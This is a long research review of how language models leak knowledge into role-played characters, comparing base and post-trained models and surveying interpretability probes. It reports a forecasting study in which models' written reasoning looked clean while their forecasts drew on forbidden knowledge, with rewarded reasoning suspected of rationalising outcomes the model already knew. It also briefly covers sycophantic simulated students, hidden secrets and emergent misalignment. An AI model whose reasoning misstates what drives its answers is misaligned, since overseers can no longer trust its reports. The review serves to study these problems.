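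When the sentence began "The cup is", base models gave the true colour in 75% to 100% of cases. This is a correct completion, because the sentence doesn't mention anyone's belief, but it may help explain how knowledge leaks into characters. People rarely say that they are giving their own view, so Anna would say "the cup is blue" rather than "I believe the cup is blue". If a model writing her line fails to attribute the words to her, the reality default would have her say red.

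In the third puzzle, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model has to say what colour Anna thinks Ben believes it is. The correct answer is blue. Base models failed in plain completion at every size up to 32 billion parameters, usually by giving the true colour. Instruction-tuned models passed from about 7 billion parameters upwards. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time and the tuned version 94%. Choosing at random between the two colours would give 50%.

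Most role-play doesn't need this sort of reasoning. To write Mira's line about the glove, a model only has to keep track of what Mira knows. But Anna, who knows the truth and is thinking about someone who doesn't, is much like a novelist writing an ignorant character. In the puzzle, the base model replaces the mistaken belief with the truth.

The jump from 9% to 94% also combines two changes, post-training and a switch from plain completion to a chat framing. Steele and colleagues report that the tuned Qwen2.5-7B was near chance on nested beliefs in plain completion and did well only in the chat framing. If "near chance" means about 50%, post-training raised the score from 9% to 50% in the same format, and the switch to chat produced the rest of the increase. At 50%, the tuned model would no longer strongly favour the true colour, but it wouldn't have learned to give the believed one. The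 paper gives no score for the base model in the chat framing, so it's unclear how much that format would have helped without post-training.

The tuned models' success also only partly carried over to a version where one character moves an object while another is away. The tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 97% on this version, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 88% on the colour version to between 57% and 65%, and mostly answered according to the order of the two locations.

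Steele and colleagues treat the base models' failure as a limit on what the models display, not as evidence that they can't reason about nested beliefs, because a different prompt removes it. Ordinary worked examples didn't help much, with accuracy at 11% for the base 7B model and 37% for the 14B one. But when the prompt led the models through the reasoning, first to Ben's belief and then to Anna's view of it, both sizes scored 99% or 100%, even with no rule for choosing the final answer. In the researchers' view, a model that can reach a perfect score with this help must already have what it needs to represent the beliefs, but lacks a cue to combine them.

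The argument is convincing within its limits, but the prompt may also supply part of the reasoning. Once the prompt points to Ben's belief, the remaining step is much easier than the original puzzle. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown whether base models can combine the steps without such help. Unaided performance matters most for role-play, because nobody prompts the model to consider Mira's state of mind before each line. A base model that can track beliefs when prompted to may still leak knowledge into a character if the prompt contains no such reminder.

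On the puzzle that states both a belief and the truth, worked examples taught a 3-billion-parameter base model to rely on the order of the clauses, and its answers about belief got worse. But with four examples, the same model reached 87% on the painter puzzle. A few-shot prompt can therefore bring out one ability in a base model and misrepresent another.

### How closely models imitate human speakers

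Kang and colleagues' experiment is closer to role-play, because their models write whole lines of dialogue. They took real conversations, removed one of the human user's lines, and had models write a replacement. The conversations came from five collections: one of Reddit threads, two of chats with AI assistants, and two of task-based dialogues about travel plans and bookings. The full results cover six matched pairs of base and post-trained models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

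One of their measures is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a model finds a piece of text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

A perplexity of 13 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. If a model has learned how people write, its perplexity should be about the same on human text as on its own. On Reddit, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B had a perplexity of 12.9 on human replies and 16.5 on its own. The tuned version scored 32.2 on human replies and 2.8 on its own, so it wrote in a narrow range that was very predictable to it and that people don't keep to.

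A second measure, MAUVE, scores from 0 to 1 how closely a collection of model replies resembles a collection of human ones. On Reddit, the six base models scored about 0.96 or 0.97 and their tuned versions between 0.41 and 0.90. But in the booking dialogues, both tuned Qwen2.5 models scored slightly higher than their base versions, and they also ordered requests, answers and thanks more like people do.

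These results support the idea that base models keep a wider range of human voices, but they don't show whether base models also limit each speaker to what that speaker would know. None of the paper's measures would detect a reply that matches human style, length and variety but contains a fact the speaker could never have learned.

The travel dialogues give a clue about how readily characters use what is in the prompt. Each simulated user had a list of wishes, such as outdoor seating, that the other speaker could not see. An automatic annotator counted how often the user expressed one of them. Tuned models averaged between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per line, base models between 0.9 and 1.2, and people 0.9. In one example, the assistant opened by asking how the user was doing. The person and the base model replied that they were fine. The tuned model said the same, then immediately asked for places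 with outdoor seating that took COVID precautions.

This is closer to permitted use than to leakage, because the user knows their own wishes. It suggests that tuned models have characters volunteer information much more often. If they treat hidden facts the same way, their characters will leak more, but only a direct test could establish this. The count may also be too high. Kang and colleagues explain that tuned models copy the wording of the list while base models paraphrase it, so the annotator finds the tuned models' wishes more easily. They attribute the difference to wording more than to frequency, although their example shows a tuned model bringing up wishes that nobody had asked about.

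The prompts also differed, so the results can't isolate the effect of training. Base models received a plain transcript, while tuned models received chat instructions to continue as the user. For the travel dialogues, both also received the list of wishes. A model trained to follow instructions might treat that list as points to cover, while a model continuing a transcript has less reason to.

Kang and colleagues remark that both base and post-trained models struggle to "unknow" things, but they give no experiment or citation to support this, so it is best read as the judgement of researchers who have worked with both. If they are right, pretraining alone is enough to cause some leakage of stored knowledge, but we can't tell from the remark which kind of model leaks more.

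One remedy being explored uses both a base model and a tuned model. The base model would write a character's line, and the tuned model would estimate how likely a person with the character's background would be to know each fact in it. If the estimate for a fact were 20%, the tuned model would accept a line containing it 20% of the time and otherwise have the base model write another line without that fact. The paper tests a simpler arrangement, in which the tuned model only chooses among lines the base model has written, but doesn't measure whether this reduces leakage.

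The three false belief papers compare base and post-trained models on the same passages, so format is less of a concern in them than in the other two papers.

| Task and source | Models | Format | Direction of difference | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where a character thinks an object is or looks for it (*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*) | 41 models, 21 of them tuned | Same unfinished passages for all; tuned models also answered questions in chat | No reliable effect of tuning, though the tuned average was higher | Some base models have no tuned partner |
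| Same passages (Kouwenhoven and colleagues) | 17 models from six families | Same unfinished passages | Tuned models slightly better | The word "thinks" shifts answers; only 12 stories |
| Same passages at successive stages of training (*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*) | OLMo 2 before and after post-training; Pythia base models | Same unfinished passages | OLMo 2 13B better after post-training when a character acts on a false belief | Possible general shift towards the first location |
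| What one character thinks another believes (Steele and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 base models up to 32B; tuned models from several families | Plain text for base models; chat framing for tuned models | Tuned models far better from about 7B | Format; base models succeed when the prompt sets out the steps |
| Writing a human user's next line (Kang and colleagues) | Six matched pairs with full results | Transcript for base models; chat instructions for tuned models | Base models usually closer to human speech | Different prompts; no measure of what the speaker could know |

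## Role-play tests run only on post-trained models

Most experiments on leakage in role-play use only chat models. Without a base model for comparison, they can't measure what post-training does to leakage. They do show how much post-trained models leak and what affects the amount. Any explanation of how base and post-trained models differ has to fit those results.

### Speech the character could not hear or understand

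Zhang's experiment is the most detailed test of in-context leakage. It has 480 scenes, each with a twin. In 288 of them, a character from a role-playing game is present while somebody says where an object is. The character can't understand the remark because it is in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, or can't hear it because the scene record marks it as inaudible. A companion who missed the remark then asks about it. The other 192 scenes are shorter and add actions the character can't see and private messages it can't read.

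The main tests cover 11 open-weight models with at most 40 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, Falcon, Seed, Mistral, gpt-oss, GLM, Nemotron and Phi families. None is described as a base model, but Zhang identifies only the Mistral model as an "Instruct" version. The others received system prompts, which base models don't normally use, but this is only indirect evidence that they were post-trained.

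Net use averaged 66.7 points when the scene record only listed the languages a character speaks, and 72.2 when it marked an English remark as inaudible. Net use was above 45 points for every model in both conditions. When Zhang replaced the speech with meaningless noise as a check, only 0.3% of replies named the hidden object or place.

Misreading the scene explains little of this. Ten of the 11 models answered the boundary question about foreign speech correctly in at least 87% of scenes, and net use in the scenes they got right was 68.4 points. The exception, GLM-4.7-Flash, answered every time that the character understood. For unheard speech, nine models were right at least 87% of the time, but Phi-4 was right only 34% of the time and Nemotron-3-Nano 54%, so some of their leaks do come from misreading. In one reply, the character contradicts itself by saying that two people are discussing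 an envelope, claiming not to "understand a word they're saying", and then adding that it has something to do with the parking lot.

Leaks also affected what characters did. In a separate test, four of the models chose which of two places a character would search. Changing which place the hidden fact pointed to shifted the choice by 49 to 63 points, depending on why the character couldn't know the fact. This is the same kind of error as sending David to the fridge for wine he last saw in the garage.

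Bigger models often leaked more. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use for foreign speech rose from 13.9 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 at 9 billion. In the Gemma 4 family, it rose from 12.8 points in the smallest model to 69.7 at 12 billion, then fell to 45.7 at 31 billion. But accuracy on the false belief task generally improves with size. Smaller models probably leak less because a model has to take in a fact and connect it to the question before it can leak it, and the smallest models may do this badly. If so, post-training could raise leakage in the same way, by making a model better at finding answers in its prompt, and permitted use would also rise.

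### Writing as the author

To test whether playing a role causes the leak, Zhang gave the 11 models the same scenes under different instructions. In one version, the model wrote the character's line as the author of the scene. In another, it described the scene as a narrator.

| Instruction | Net use, speech not understood | Net use, speech not heard | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the character | 82 | 87 | 88% |
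| Write the line as the author | 76 | 81 | 84% |
| Describe the scene as a narrator | 95 | 97 | 98% |

The figures in the last row confirm that the models had the fact available. They don't count as leaks, because a narrator is free to tell the reader everything. The figures for the author do count, because the line still belongs to a character who doesn't know the fact. They are only six points lower than those for role-play, and part of that drop may be because characters said less, since permitted use also fell, by four points.

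Telling a model to "be" the character therefore seems to make little difference, as the knowing-author explanation predicts. The answer-seeking explanation also fits, because the companion asks the same question under both instructions. A base model continuing a story is already in something like the author's position, so testing one on these scenes would help separate the two explanations.

Making the model work out the character's view first did help. Zhang had models list what the character could perceive and understand, then answer from the list. Net use fell by 65% on average, while permitted use dropped by only two points. The four models that wrote clean lists leaked almost nothing afterwards. The others often listed the hidden fact, and six models listed unheard speech as heard in 39% to 93% of cases. Similarly, Steele and colleagues found that base models failed on nested beliefs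 until the prompt led them through the steps. The tasks differ, but both results suggest that a model can have the information it needs about a character's view and still not use it unprompted.

### How much the layout matters

Gemma-4-31B had a net use of 51 points for unheard speech in the longer game scenes but no more than 4 in the shorter scenes, even though the boundary was the same. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 60 and 9. To find the cause, Zhang replaced one part of the shorter scenes' prompt at a time with its counterpart from the game scenes. The table gives the net use for some of the models.

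| Model | Original prompt | System prompt changed | Character description changed | Layout changed | Question changed | All four changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 62 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 10 | 68 | 19 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 26 | 70 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 72 | 64 | 73 | 73 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | under 1 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 13 |

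The layout of the scene record made most of the difference for Gemma-4-31B, as the character description did for Qwen3.8-27B. For Falcon-H1-34B, the wording of the question had the largest effect. The pattern held on 96 new scenes, where changing the layout alone raised Gemma-4-31B's score from 0 to 96 points. Whichever parts of the prompt changed, open-weight models used the same speech in at least 69% of replies when the character could hear it, so the low scores don't mean that characters had stopped talking.

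A comparison with a base model could therefore suggest that post-training reduces leakage or increases it, depending on the prompt. Suppose that the base version of Gemma-4-31B had a net use of 30 points. Post-training would appear to have eliminated leakage if we used the post-trained model's score on the original prompt, but to have doubled it if we used the score on the changed layout. A near-zero score in a single format also doesn't show that the model has learned a general rule about what characters can know.

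Worked examples can have a large effect too. In an exploratory analysis of four models, Zhang found that a few-shot prompt reduced net use by 40 points. Base models usually need such examples to answer at all, so comparing a base model with examples to a post-trained model without them could make the base model look much more careful than it is. The effect depends on the task, however. When Ahn and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo four examples before asking characters about their own futures, its score rose only from 46.5% to 47%.

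### Facts the network learned in training

That result comes from *TIMECHARA*, the early benchmark for stored-knowledge leakage. It has 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, with each character placed at a particular moment in the story. The prompt told models not to mention later events. According to a GPT-4 judge given the correct timeline, GPT-4o kept within the character's knowledge in 46% of replies to questions about the character's future, compared with 46.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, 44.5% for Mistral 7B Instruct and 29% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

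Ahn and colleagues then added a step in which the model worked out when the event in the question took place. If the event lay in the character's future, the next prompt included that fact. GPT-4o's score rose to 94.5%. Under the original instruction, the model had to notice for itself that a question was about the character's future, which seems to have been the hard part. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose only to 47.5%.

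*CHARM* let models decline to answer, but its headline figures combine leaked facts with invented answers. In one item, Shakespeare is asked who taught Beth Harmon, the fictional chess prodigy of *The Queen's Gambit*, to play. The correct response is to decline. A model that has Shakespeare name Mr. Shaibel, the custodian, has leaked a fact. Having him name the president of the local chess club also oversteps the role, but that answer is false and requires no knowledge Shakespeare lacked.

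Han and colleagues report how often the models chose the true answer, which makes it possible to separate the two. The table covers the 732 questions about people and characters from outside the speaker's world and gives the paper's counts as percentages.

| Model | Denied knowing the person but answered anyway | Denied knowing the person but gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 8.2% |
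| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 70.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 55.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.3% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.1% | 13.8% |

GPT-4o is one of the two worst models by the first measure but the best by the second, because most of its answers were wrong. GPT-5.5, a later model from the same company, gave the true answer in most cases. To check that the correct answers weren't lucky guesses, Han and colleagues had each model play Beth Harmon and asked who taught her. GPT-5.5 also got this right in 98% of the cases where it had given the true answer as Shakespeare, and Gemini-3.5-Flash did so in all of its cases. Qwen3-8B did so in only half, so its real leak rate may be lower than the rate in the table.

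The same model can also treat different boundaries very differently, which a single leak rate would hide. When historical characters were asked about modern things such as smartphones, GPT-5.5 denied knowing the thing but answered anyway 4.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for questions about people from another world.

Stored knowledge can also influence a character who never mentions it. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personas that stand in for people in consumer surveys. They paired obscure real items with invented ones with similar names, such as psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". They discarded any invented name that one of the tested models claimed to recognise, which removed 697 of 1,158 candidates. The prompt specified that the persona had never heard of either item, and the same persona then rated both from 1 to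 7. The invented item serves as the matched absent fact in net use, since a persona's general attitude to unfamiliar products should affect both ratings equally.

In two models, each asked 96 direct questions, the personas always denied knowing the real items. But they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented items paired with them. This is the average over 88 pairs and five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families, and all five models showed the gap. The effect is small. By comparison, a persona described as an expert and free to use what it knew rated good items at least 2.8 points above bad ones.

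Real names may just sound more familiar, so Lee and colleagues also looked at items with a bad record. Household chemicals with known hazards scored 0.57 points lower than their twins on how safe they were to use at home. Familiarity alone should have raised their ratings, so the facts seem to have had an effect. However, brands with a bad record scored 0.63 points higher than their twins on how likely the persona was to buy from them. Familiarity and facts may both affect the ratings, in proportions that depend on the question, although the researchers noticed this split only after seeing that the overall average for bad items was near zero.

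The invented names weren't perfectly neutral either. With no persona in the prompt, models rated the invented twins of good items 0.79 points above the twins of bad ones. Some of the gap between real and invented items could therefore come from clues in the names, which a person who had never heard of the product could also pick up. Lee and colleagues had no human ratings to settle this. Still, a test that counts only mentions of the hidden fact would have found no leakage.

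A third way of detecting silent leaks is to see whether a speaker is suspiciously good at predicting the past. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models more than 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and told them to use only what was known before 1 January 2023. The speaker here has no name or personality, only a date beyond which it should know nothing. About 200 of the questions had been settled before any model's training data ended, so the models had probably seen the outcomes. The rest were settled after all the models' data ended. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score:

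Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the models had ignored their knowledge, they would have done equally well on both sets. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets. The advantage was largest for politics, where widely reported events may be harder to ignore.

The older questions weren't much easier in themselves. Early forecasts by people on Metaculus scored 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the newer ones. On questions settled in late 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but not by GPT-5.1's, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on events that neither could have seen.

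Asking the models to reason first didn't solve the problem. An automated check found no reference to later events in about 98% of the written reasoning, yet the forecasts were too accurate. The three models trained specifically for reasoning kept a larger advantage than the other six, 0.086 against 0.064 in Brier score when they answered directly. Li and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers teaches a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning for an outcome it has already learned. This is close to the answer-seeking explanation. However, the two groups contain different models, so something other than reasoning training may explain the gap.

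### Skills the character should lack

A character can also be too good at a task without using facts it shouldn't know. The simulated pupils in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* far outscored real ones, even though the prompt included a warning that the pupil "may not always answer correctly". The answers were in a text the character had just read, so this isn't knowledge leakage in the strict sense. The better of the two Gemini models tested was the less realistic, much as larger models in Zhang's tests often leaked more.

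Simulated pupils who have already made a mistake are closer to leakage, because the correct answer is then something they don't know. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, had seven instruction-tuned models play a student with a wrong answer. A student might think, for example, that 82 − 25 is 63, because they always subtract the smaller digit from the larger. The teacher's feedback then addressed that misconception, addressed a different one, or just said that the answer was wrong. Only the first kind should reliably lead the student to 57. The researchers measured this with a selective flip score:

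selective flip score = F(right feedback) − ½ × [F(wrong feedback) + F(no detail)]

F is the share of replies in which the student switches to the correct answer. On arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B's students switched 94% of the time after feedback on the right misconception, 93% after feedback on the wrong one, and 92% when simply told they were wrong. Qwen3-4B's score was therefore close to zero, and no model scored above 0.14. The students seemed to be solving the problem again with the network's own ability.

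The prompt gave only the student's wrong answer, not the misconception behind it, so the models may have had little basis for maintaining the error. But when Do and colleagues asked for the student's reasoning first, several of the stronger models described the right misconception and then dropped it as soon as the teacher objected. The study did not compare the models with real pupils, some of whom would also find the answer after being told to try again.

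### Why post-trained models differ so much

Zhang also ran the game scenes on six proprietary models, and most of them hardly leaked. When the companion asked what had been said, net use was at most 1 point for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, 5.4 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, however the scene stated the boundary. The 11 open-weight models averaged more than 80 points on the same question. These five proprietary models used the fact in about 99% of replies when the character was allowed to know it, so their characters weren't just being evasive.

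Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, with a net use of 26 points when the scene listed the character's languages and 35.8 points when the scene directly marked the speech as not understood. With more reasoning before each reply, the 26 points fell to 3, and permitted use stayed at 100%. Most open-weight models gained little from reasoning, so its benefit seems to depend on the model. Some proprietary models couldn't run without reasoning, while the open-weight models had it switched off, which may have widened the gap between proprietary and open-weight models.

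Model size alone doesn't explain the gap, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, had a net use of 71.2 points for foreign speech and 78.3 for unheard speech. Not all the low scorers had learned a rule that holds across prompts, either. When Zhang changed all four parts of the prompt in the shorter scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points, while GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at zero.

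Post-trained models therefore range from almost no leakage to leakage in most replies on identical scenes. The simplest reading is that different kinds of post-training affect leakage differently. A developer who rewards characters for staying within their knowledge may get a very different model from one who mainly rewards helpful answers. The range alone doesn't prove this, because the models also differ in pretraining, and their base versions might already have leaked at very different rates.

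Do and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared each model before and after further training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples of students who corrected themselves only when the feedback addressed their actual misconception. The model's selective flip score on arithmetic problems rose by 0.555 from near zero. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 0.447 on the same problems, but by only 0.09 on a harder set with more finely divided misconceptions. Some of the improvement carried over to problems from a dataset the models hadn't trained on. Both models had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show how that first round had affected them. But it shows that further training can make a character keep a mistaken belief it would otherwise abandon.

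Comparing one base model with its post-trained version would therefore measure only the effect of that developer's training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro might leak more than its base model and GPT-6 Sol less than its own, even if the two base models leaked equally.

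## Evidence from inside the networks

On identical scenes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's characters leak knowledge in most replies and GPT-6 Sol's hardly ever do. We can't tell from the replies whether post-training gave either network new knowledge or changed how it uses knowledge it already had. Researchers can investigate this by examining the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Nobody appears to have done this yet for a base model and its post-trained version while their characters spoke freely, so the evidence is indirect, though some of it compares such pairs on simpler tasks.

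### Probes and activation swaps

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it has a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations at the last layer determine the next word.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. To test whether a network distinguishes true statements from false ones, they feed it many of each and record the activations. One kind of probe just compares the two averages:

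w = average activation for true statements − average activation for false statements

The probe then scores a new statement by how far its activation extends along the direction w. If the scores separate new true statements from new false ones, the activations carry information about truth. But a probe can't show whether the network uses that information when it writes.

An activation swap tests whether part of a network's activations controls its output. Researchers run the network on two texts, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. In a simple case from Steele and colleagues, a model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue, and answers "blue" when asked what she thinks. The researchers then copy in one small slice of the activations from a second text, where the colour is red, and change nothing else. The answer changes to "red", so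 the slice controls the answer.

Swaps can also mislead, because researchers often search for the slice that changes the output most, and this may be one the network doesn't normally use. They can check by removing the slice during an ordinary run. If the network depends on it, the ability should disappear.

### How base models separate belief from truth

In Steele and colleagues' puzzle, Anna believes that a red cup is blue. The network might keep beliefs in one place and facts in another. The researchers tested this in three base models, again with worked examples in the prompt.

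Researchers first found a slice of the activations that they could swap to change the model's answer about what Anna thinks. They then swapped the same slice to change its answer about what is true. The second swap worked almost as well as the first, though it should have done nothing if the slice held only beliefs. On a scale where 0 means no better than a random slice and 1 means full control, the transfer was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B.

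Steele and colleagues call this slice the value slot. It encodes the believed colour and the true colour in the same form, with nothing to mark one as Anna's. A probe on the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B still identified, with perfect accuracy, whether a colour word came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality. So the information is present at the word, but not in the slice that controls the answer.

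The model chooses between the two colours at the end of the question. To find this choice, the researchers took a slice from a separate text describing somebody's belief about a different object in a different colour, such as a green hat. They copied it into an unfinished sentence about the cup that the model would normally complete with the true colour, red. If the slice carried a colour, the answer would become green. If it carried an instruction to read out the belief, the answer would become the believed colour, blue. It became blue in every case.

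The researchers call this second slice the router. Belief and reality have separate routers, and using the wrong one produced at most 28% of the effect. They then removed each router from ordinary runs, with no swapping.

| Model and question | Correct normally | Correct without the matching router |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, what the character believes | 95.6% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B, what is true | 100% | 2.2% |
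| Qwen2.5-7B, what the character believes | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, what is true | 77% | 2% |

Removing the belief router shifted the answers towards the true colour, while removing a random slice hardly changed them. This is close to an artificial leak, because the text still states Anna's belief and the network has still processed it, but the answer about her now follows the truth. A fault in selecting a character's belief could therefore cause leakage even if the network hasn't lost track of that belief. This fits Zhang's finding that models often answer the boundary question correctly and leak anyway.

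A belief can reach the slot either because the text states it or because the model infers it from what the character saw. In base models, a slice trained on one kind of belief had between 74% and 97% of its usual control over the other, so both kinds end up in largely the same place. Only inferred beliefs depend on what the character could see. When the researchers added a clause about what Anna could see to a text that already stated her belief, the answer stayed the same in 95% to 100% of cases.

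It's less clear how well this mechanism describes role-play. The models completed a narrator's sentence about Anna, and the sentence's opening words signal that a belief is coming. A line spoken by Anna would lack that signal. Anna also has a false belief, which gives the router a colour to select. Mira Sen never heard where the glove was, so she has no belief about its location. The hidden location may be the only answer available, and the model must avoid using it. The tests also use a few short templates and models of 7 or 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models answered both questions reliably in only one of five samples of items.

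### Looking back at what a character saw

A related experiment does include characters who lack knowledge. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote stories in which two characters each fill an opaque container with a drink, such as beer or coffee. The model must answer "unknown" when a character has no way of knowing what is inside a container. The researchers studied three post-trained models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

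As it reads, the network marks which character, container and drink came first and which came second, instead of updating a list of everyone's beliefs. It uses these markers to find the answer once somebody asks a question. Prakash and colleagues call each step of this search a lookback. It works rather like a library catalogue number, which leads the reader to the shelf with the same number.

In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the question about Carla first leads to the marker for her drink, "second", which the model then uses to fetch the word "coffee". The evidence for these two steps comes from an experiment in which researchers copied activations into the original run from another story, where Carla came first and her drink was tea. When they copied activations in the last layers, the model answered "tea", because it had already fetched the word. When they did so between layers 34 and 52, the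 model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the original one. At those layers, the activations carried the marker "first", and the model then used it to fetch the first drink in the original story.

When the story says that one character can see the other, a third lookback connects the observer to the other character's action. The researchers tested this on a story with a sentence saying that Bob couldn't see Carla. When they replaced that sentence's activations with those from a sentence saying he could, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. The swap worked at the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23 and at the question from layer 31 onwards. Between those ranges, it worked only when made in both places at once, presumably because the two markers have to match.

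On this account, the model reconstructs a character's knowledge from the text when needed. Mira's ignorance would depend on the model using the line that says she can't hear. If a companion asks where the glove is, attention could also go straight to Alex's remark, bypassing Mira's view. That would produce a leak, but nobody has traced one this way. Prakash and colleagues analysed only 80 stories that the model answered correctly, so their account covers only correct answers. It also doesn't show whether base models use the same steps, although Steele and colleagues found that base models' answers depend on visibility in the way we would expect from a lookback.

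### Right answers behind wrong ones

If the network computes the truth while a character says something false, the truth can leak. Two older studies tested whether this happens. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models worked examples with wrong labels, such as positive sentences labelled negative, and then a new item to classify. They also used a method called the logit lens to read off what the model would have answered if it had stopped at an earlier layer.

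In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were right or wrong. After a certain layer, the wrong examples began to lower accuracy. With wrong examples, GPT-J, a base model, scored 37.4%, but it scored 47.7% when the researchers switched off its later layers. The drop came mainly from attention heads, the components that bring information forward from earlier tokens. Removing five heads that copied wrong labels reduced the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples by 38.9% on average.

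The study covered eight base models and instruction-tuned versions of three of them, and all 11 did better when stopped early. A network evidently doesn't need post-training to compute a better answer than it gives. Some models gained much less than others, and GPT-NeoX rose only from 45.2% to 46.1%, which is within the margin of error. The result also suggests a way the examples in a few-shot prompt could affect leakage, since a base model may copy their pattern in its late layers regardless of what it has computed about the scene.

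In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models, including Pythia and Llama-2, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. When checking addition, for instance, the Bob character accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes on Alice's answers and applied them to Bob's.

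The probes mostly still found the correct answer when the model wrote Bob's wrong one. Their performance is given as AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between a probe that tracks Bob's answers and one that tracks the truth. On questions harder than those in its training, it recovered 75% of a gap that ran from 0.53 to 0.87, for an AUROC of about 0.79.

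The network therefore represented the right answer while writing as a character who got it wrong. But the fine-tuning encouraged this, since it also trained the network to answer correctly as Alice. Some of Bob's errors depend on the correct answer, because a model has to work out the sum before it can raise the first digit. Neither condition applies when a base model continues a story about a student who is poor at arithmetic, so the model might never compute the correct answer.

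Later work studies secrets rather than wrong answers. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a word without saying it. They recovered the word with the logit lens and with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features. Methods that used only the model's replies also worked, so the secret affected what the model wrote. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report hidden knowledge. Neither paper compares a base model with its post-trained version, but both illustrate that a network can hold a fact that its current character doesn't state.

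### What happens to truth during role-play

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used truth probes to test whether playing a historical figure changes which statements a model represents internally as true. For example, a model playing someone who believes the sun goes round the earth might start to represent that claim as true. Prompts, worked examples and fine-tuning on a persona all produced convincing characters, but the probes' readings hardly changed, so the network still separated true statements from false ones much as before.

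More intensive character training did start to shift the readings, most clearly in the larger model. The biggest shifts came with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Post-training is also extended training in one character, the Assistant, so a post-trained model's truth representations might have shifted towards that character's views, which matters when comparing it with a base model. Since the Assistant is supposed to be truthful, such a shift would be hard to notice on ordinary facts.

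The readings can also depend on the subject. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed two ready-made conversations to a Gemma model. In one, the speaker discussed whether it was conscious, and in the other, the speaker talked about the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The model's representations of general facts stayed roughly the same, but its representations of questions related to the conversation changed considerably. A probe that tests only general knowledge could therefore miss changes in how the model represents the facts a scene is about.

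Role-playing dead historical figures is a closer test of whether stored knowledge leaks into characters. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four post-trained models play 100 people who died between 1890 and 1993, then asked them about American presidents, including some who took office after the character's death. Outside role-play, the models always answered correctly.

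Llama-3.1-8B's characters declined 18.7% of the questions about later presidents but answered 93.8%. The figures overlap because characters often did both. When asked about the 46th president, the Marie Curie character said she didn't know and then added, "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden." Claude 3.7 Sonnet's characters declined 9.6% of the time, and those of Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1-nano declined less than 3% of the time.

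Bai and colleagues used probes to find out why. When they told Llama "You are" a certain person, a probe detected whether that person was dead with about 85% accuracy. When they asked Llama to say something about the same person, accuracy was nearly 100%. They used a second set of probes to detect whether the person was alive in a given year. These probes performed poorly near the year of death in both conditions, which may be why characters became only gradually more reluctant to answer as the questions moved past that year.

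Role-play also disrupted how the network represented dates. A probe's error in estimating the year of a presidential term rose from 2.6 years outside role-play to 10.8 years within it, and for Gemma from 2.2 to 5.4 years. Bai and colleagues think these shifts explain why the models made some mistakes about presidents only when playing characters. Their test with artworks makes me less sure that the link between the shifts and the mistakes is simple.

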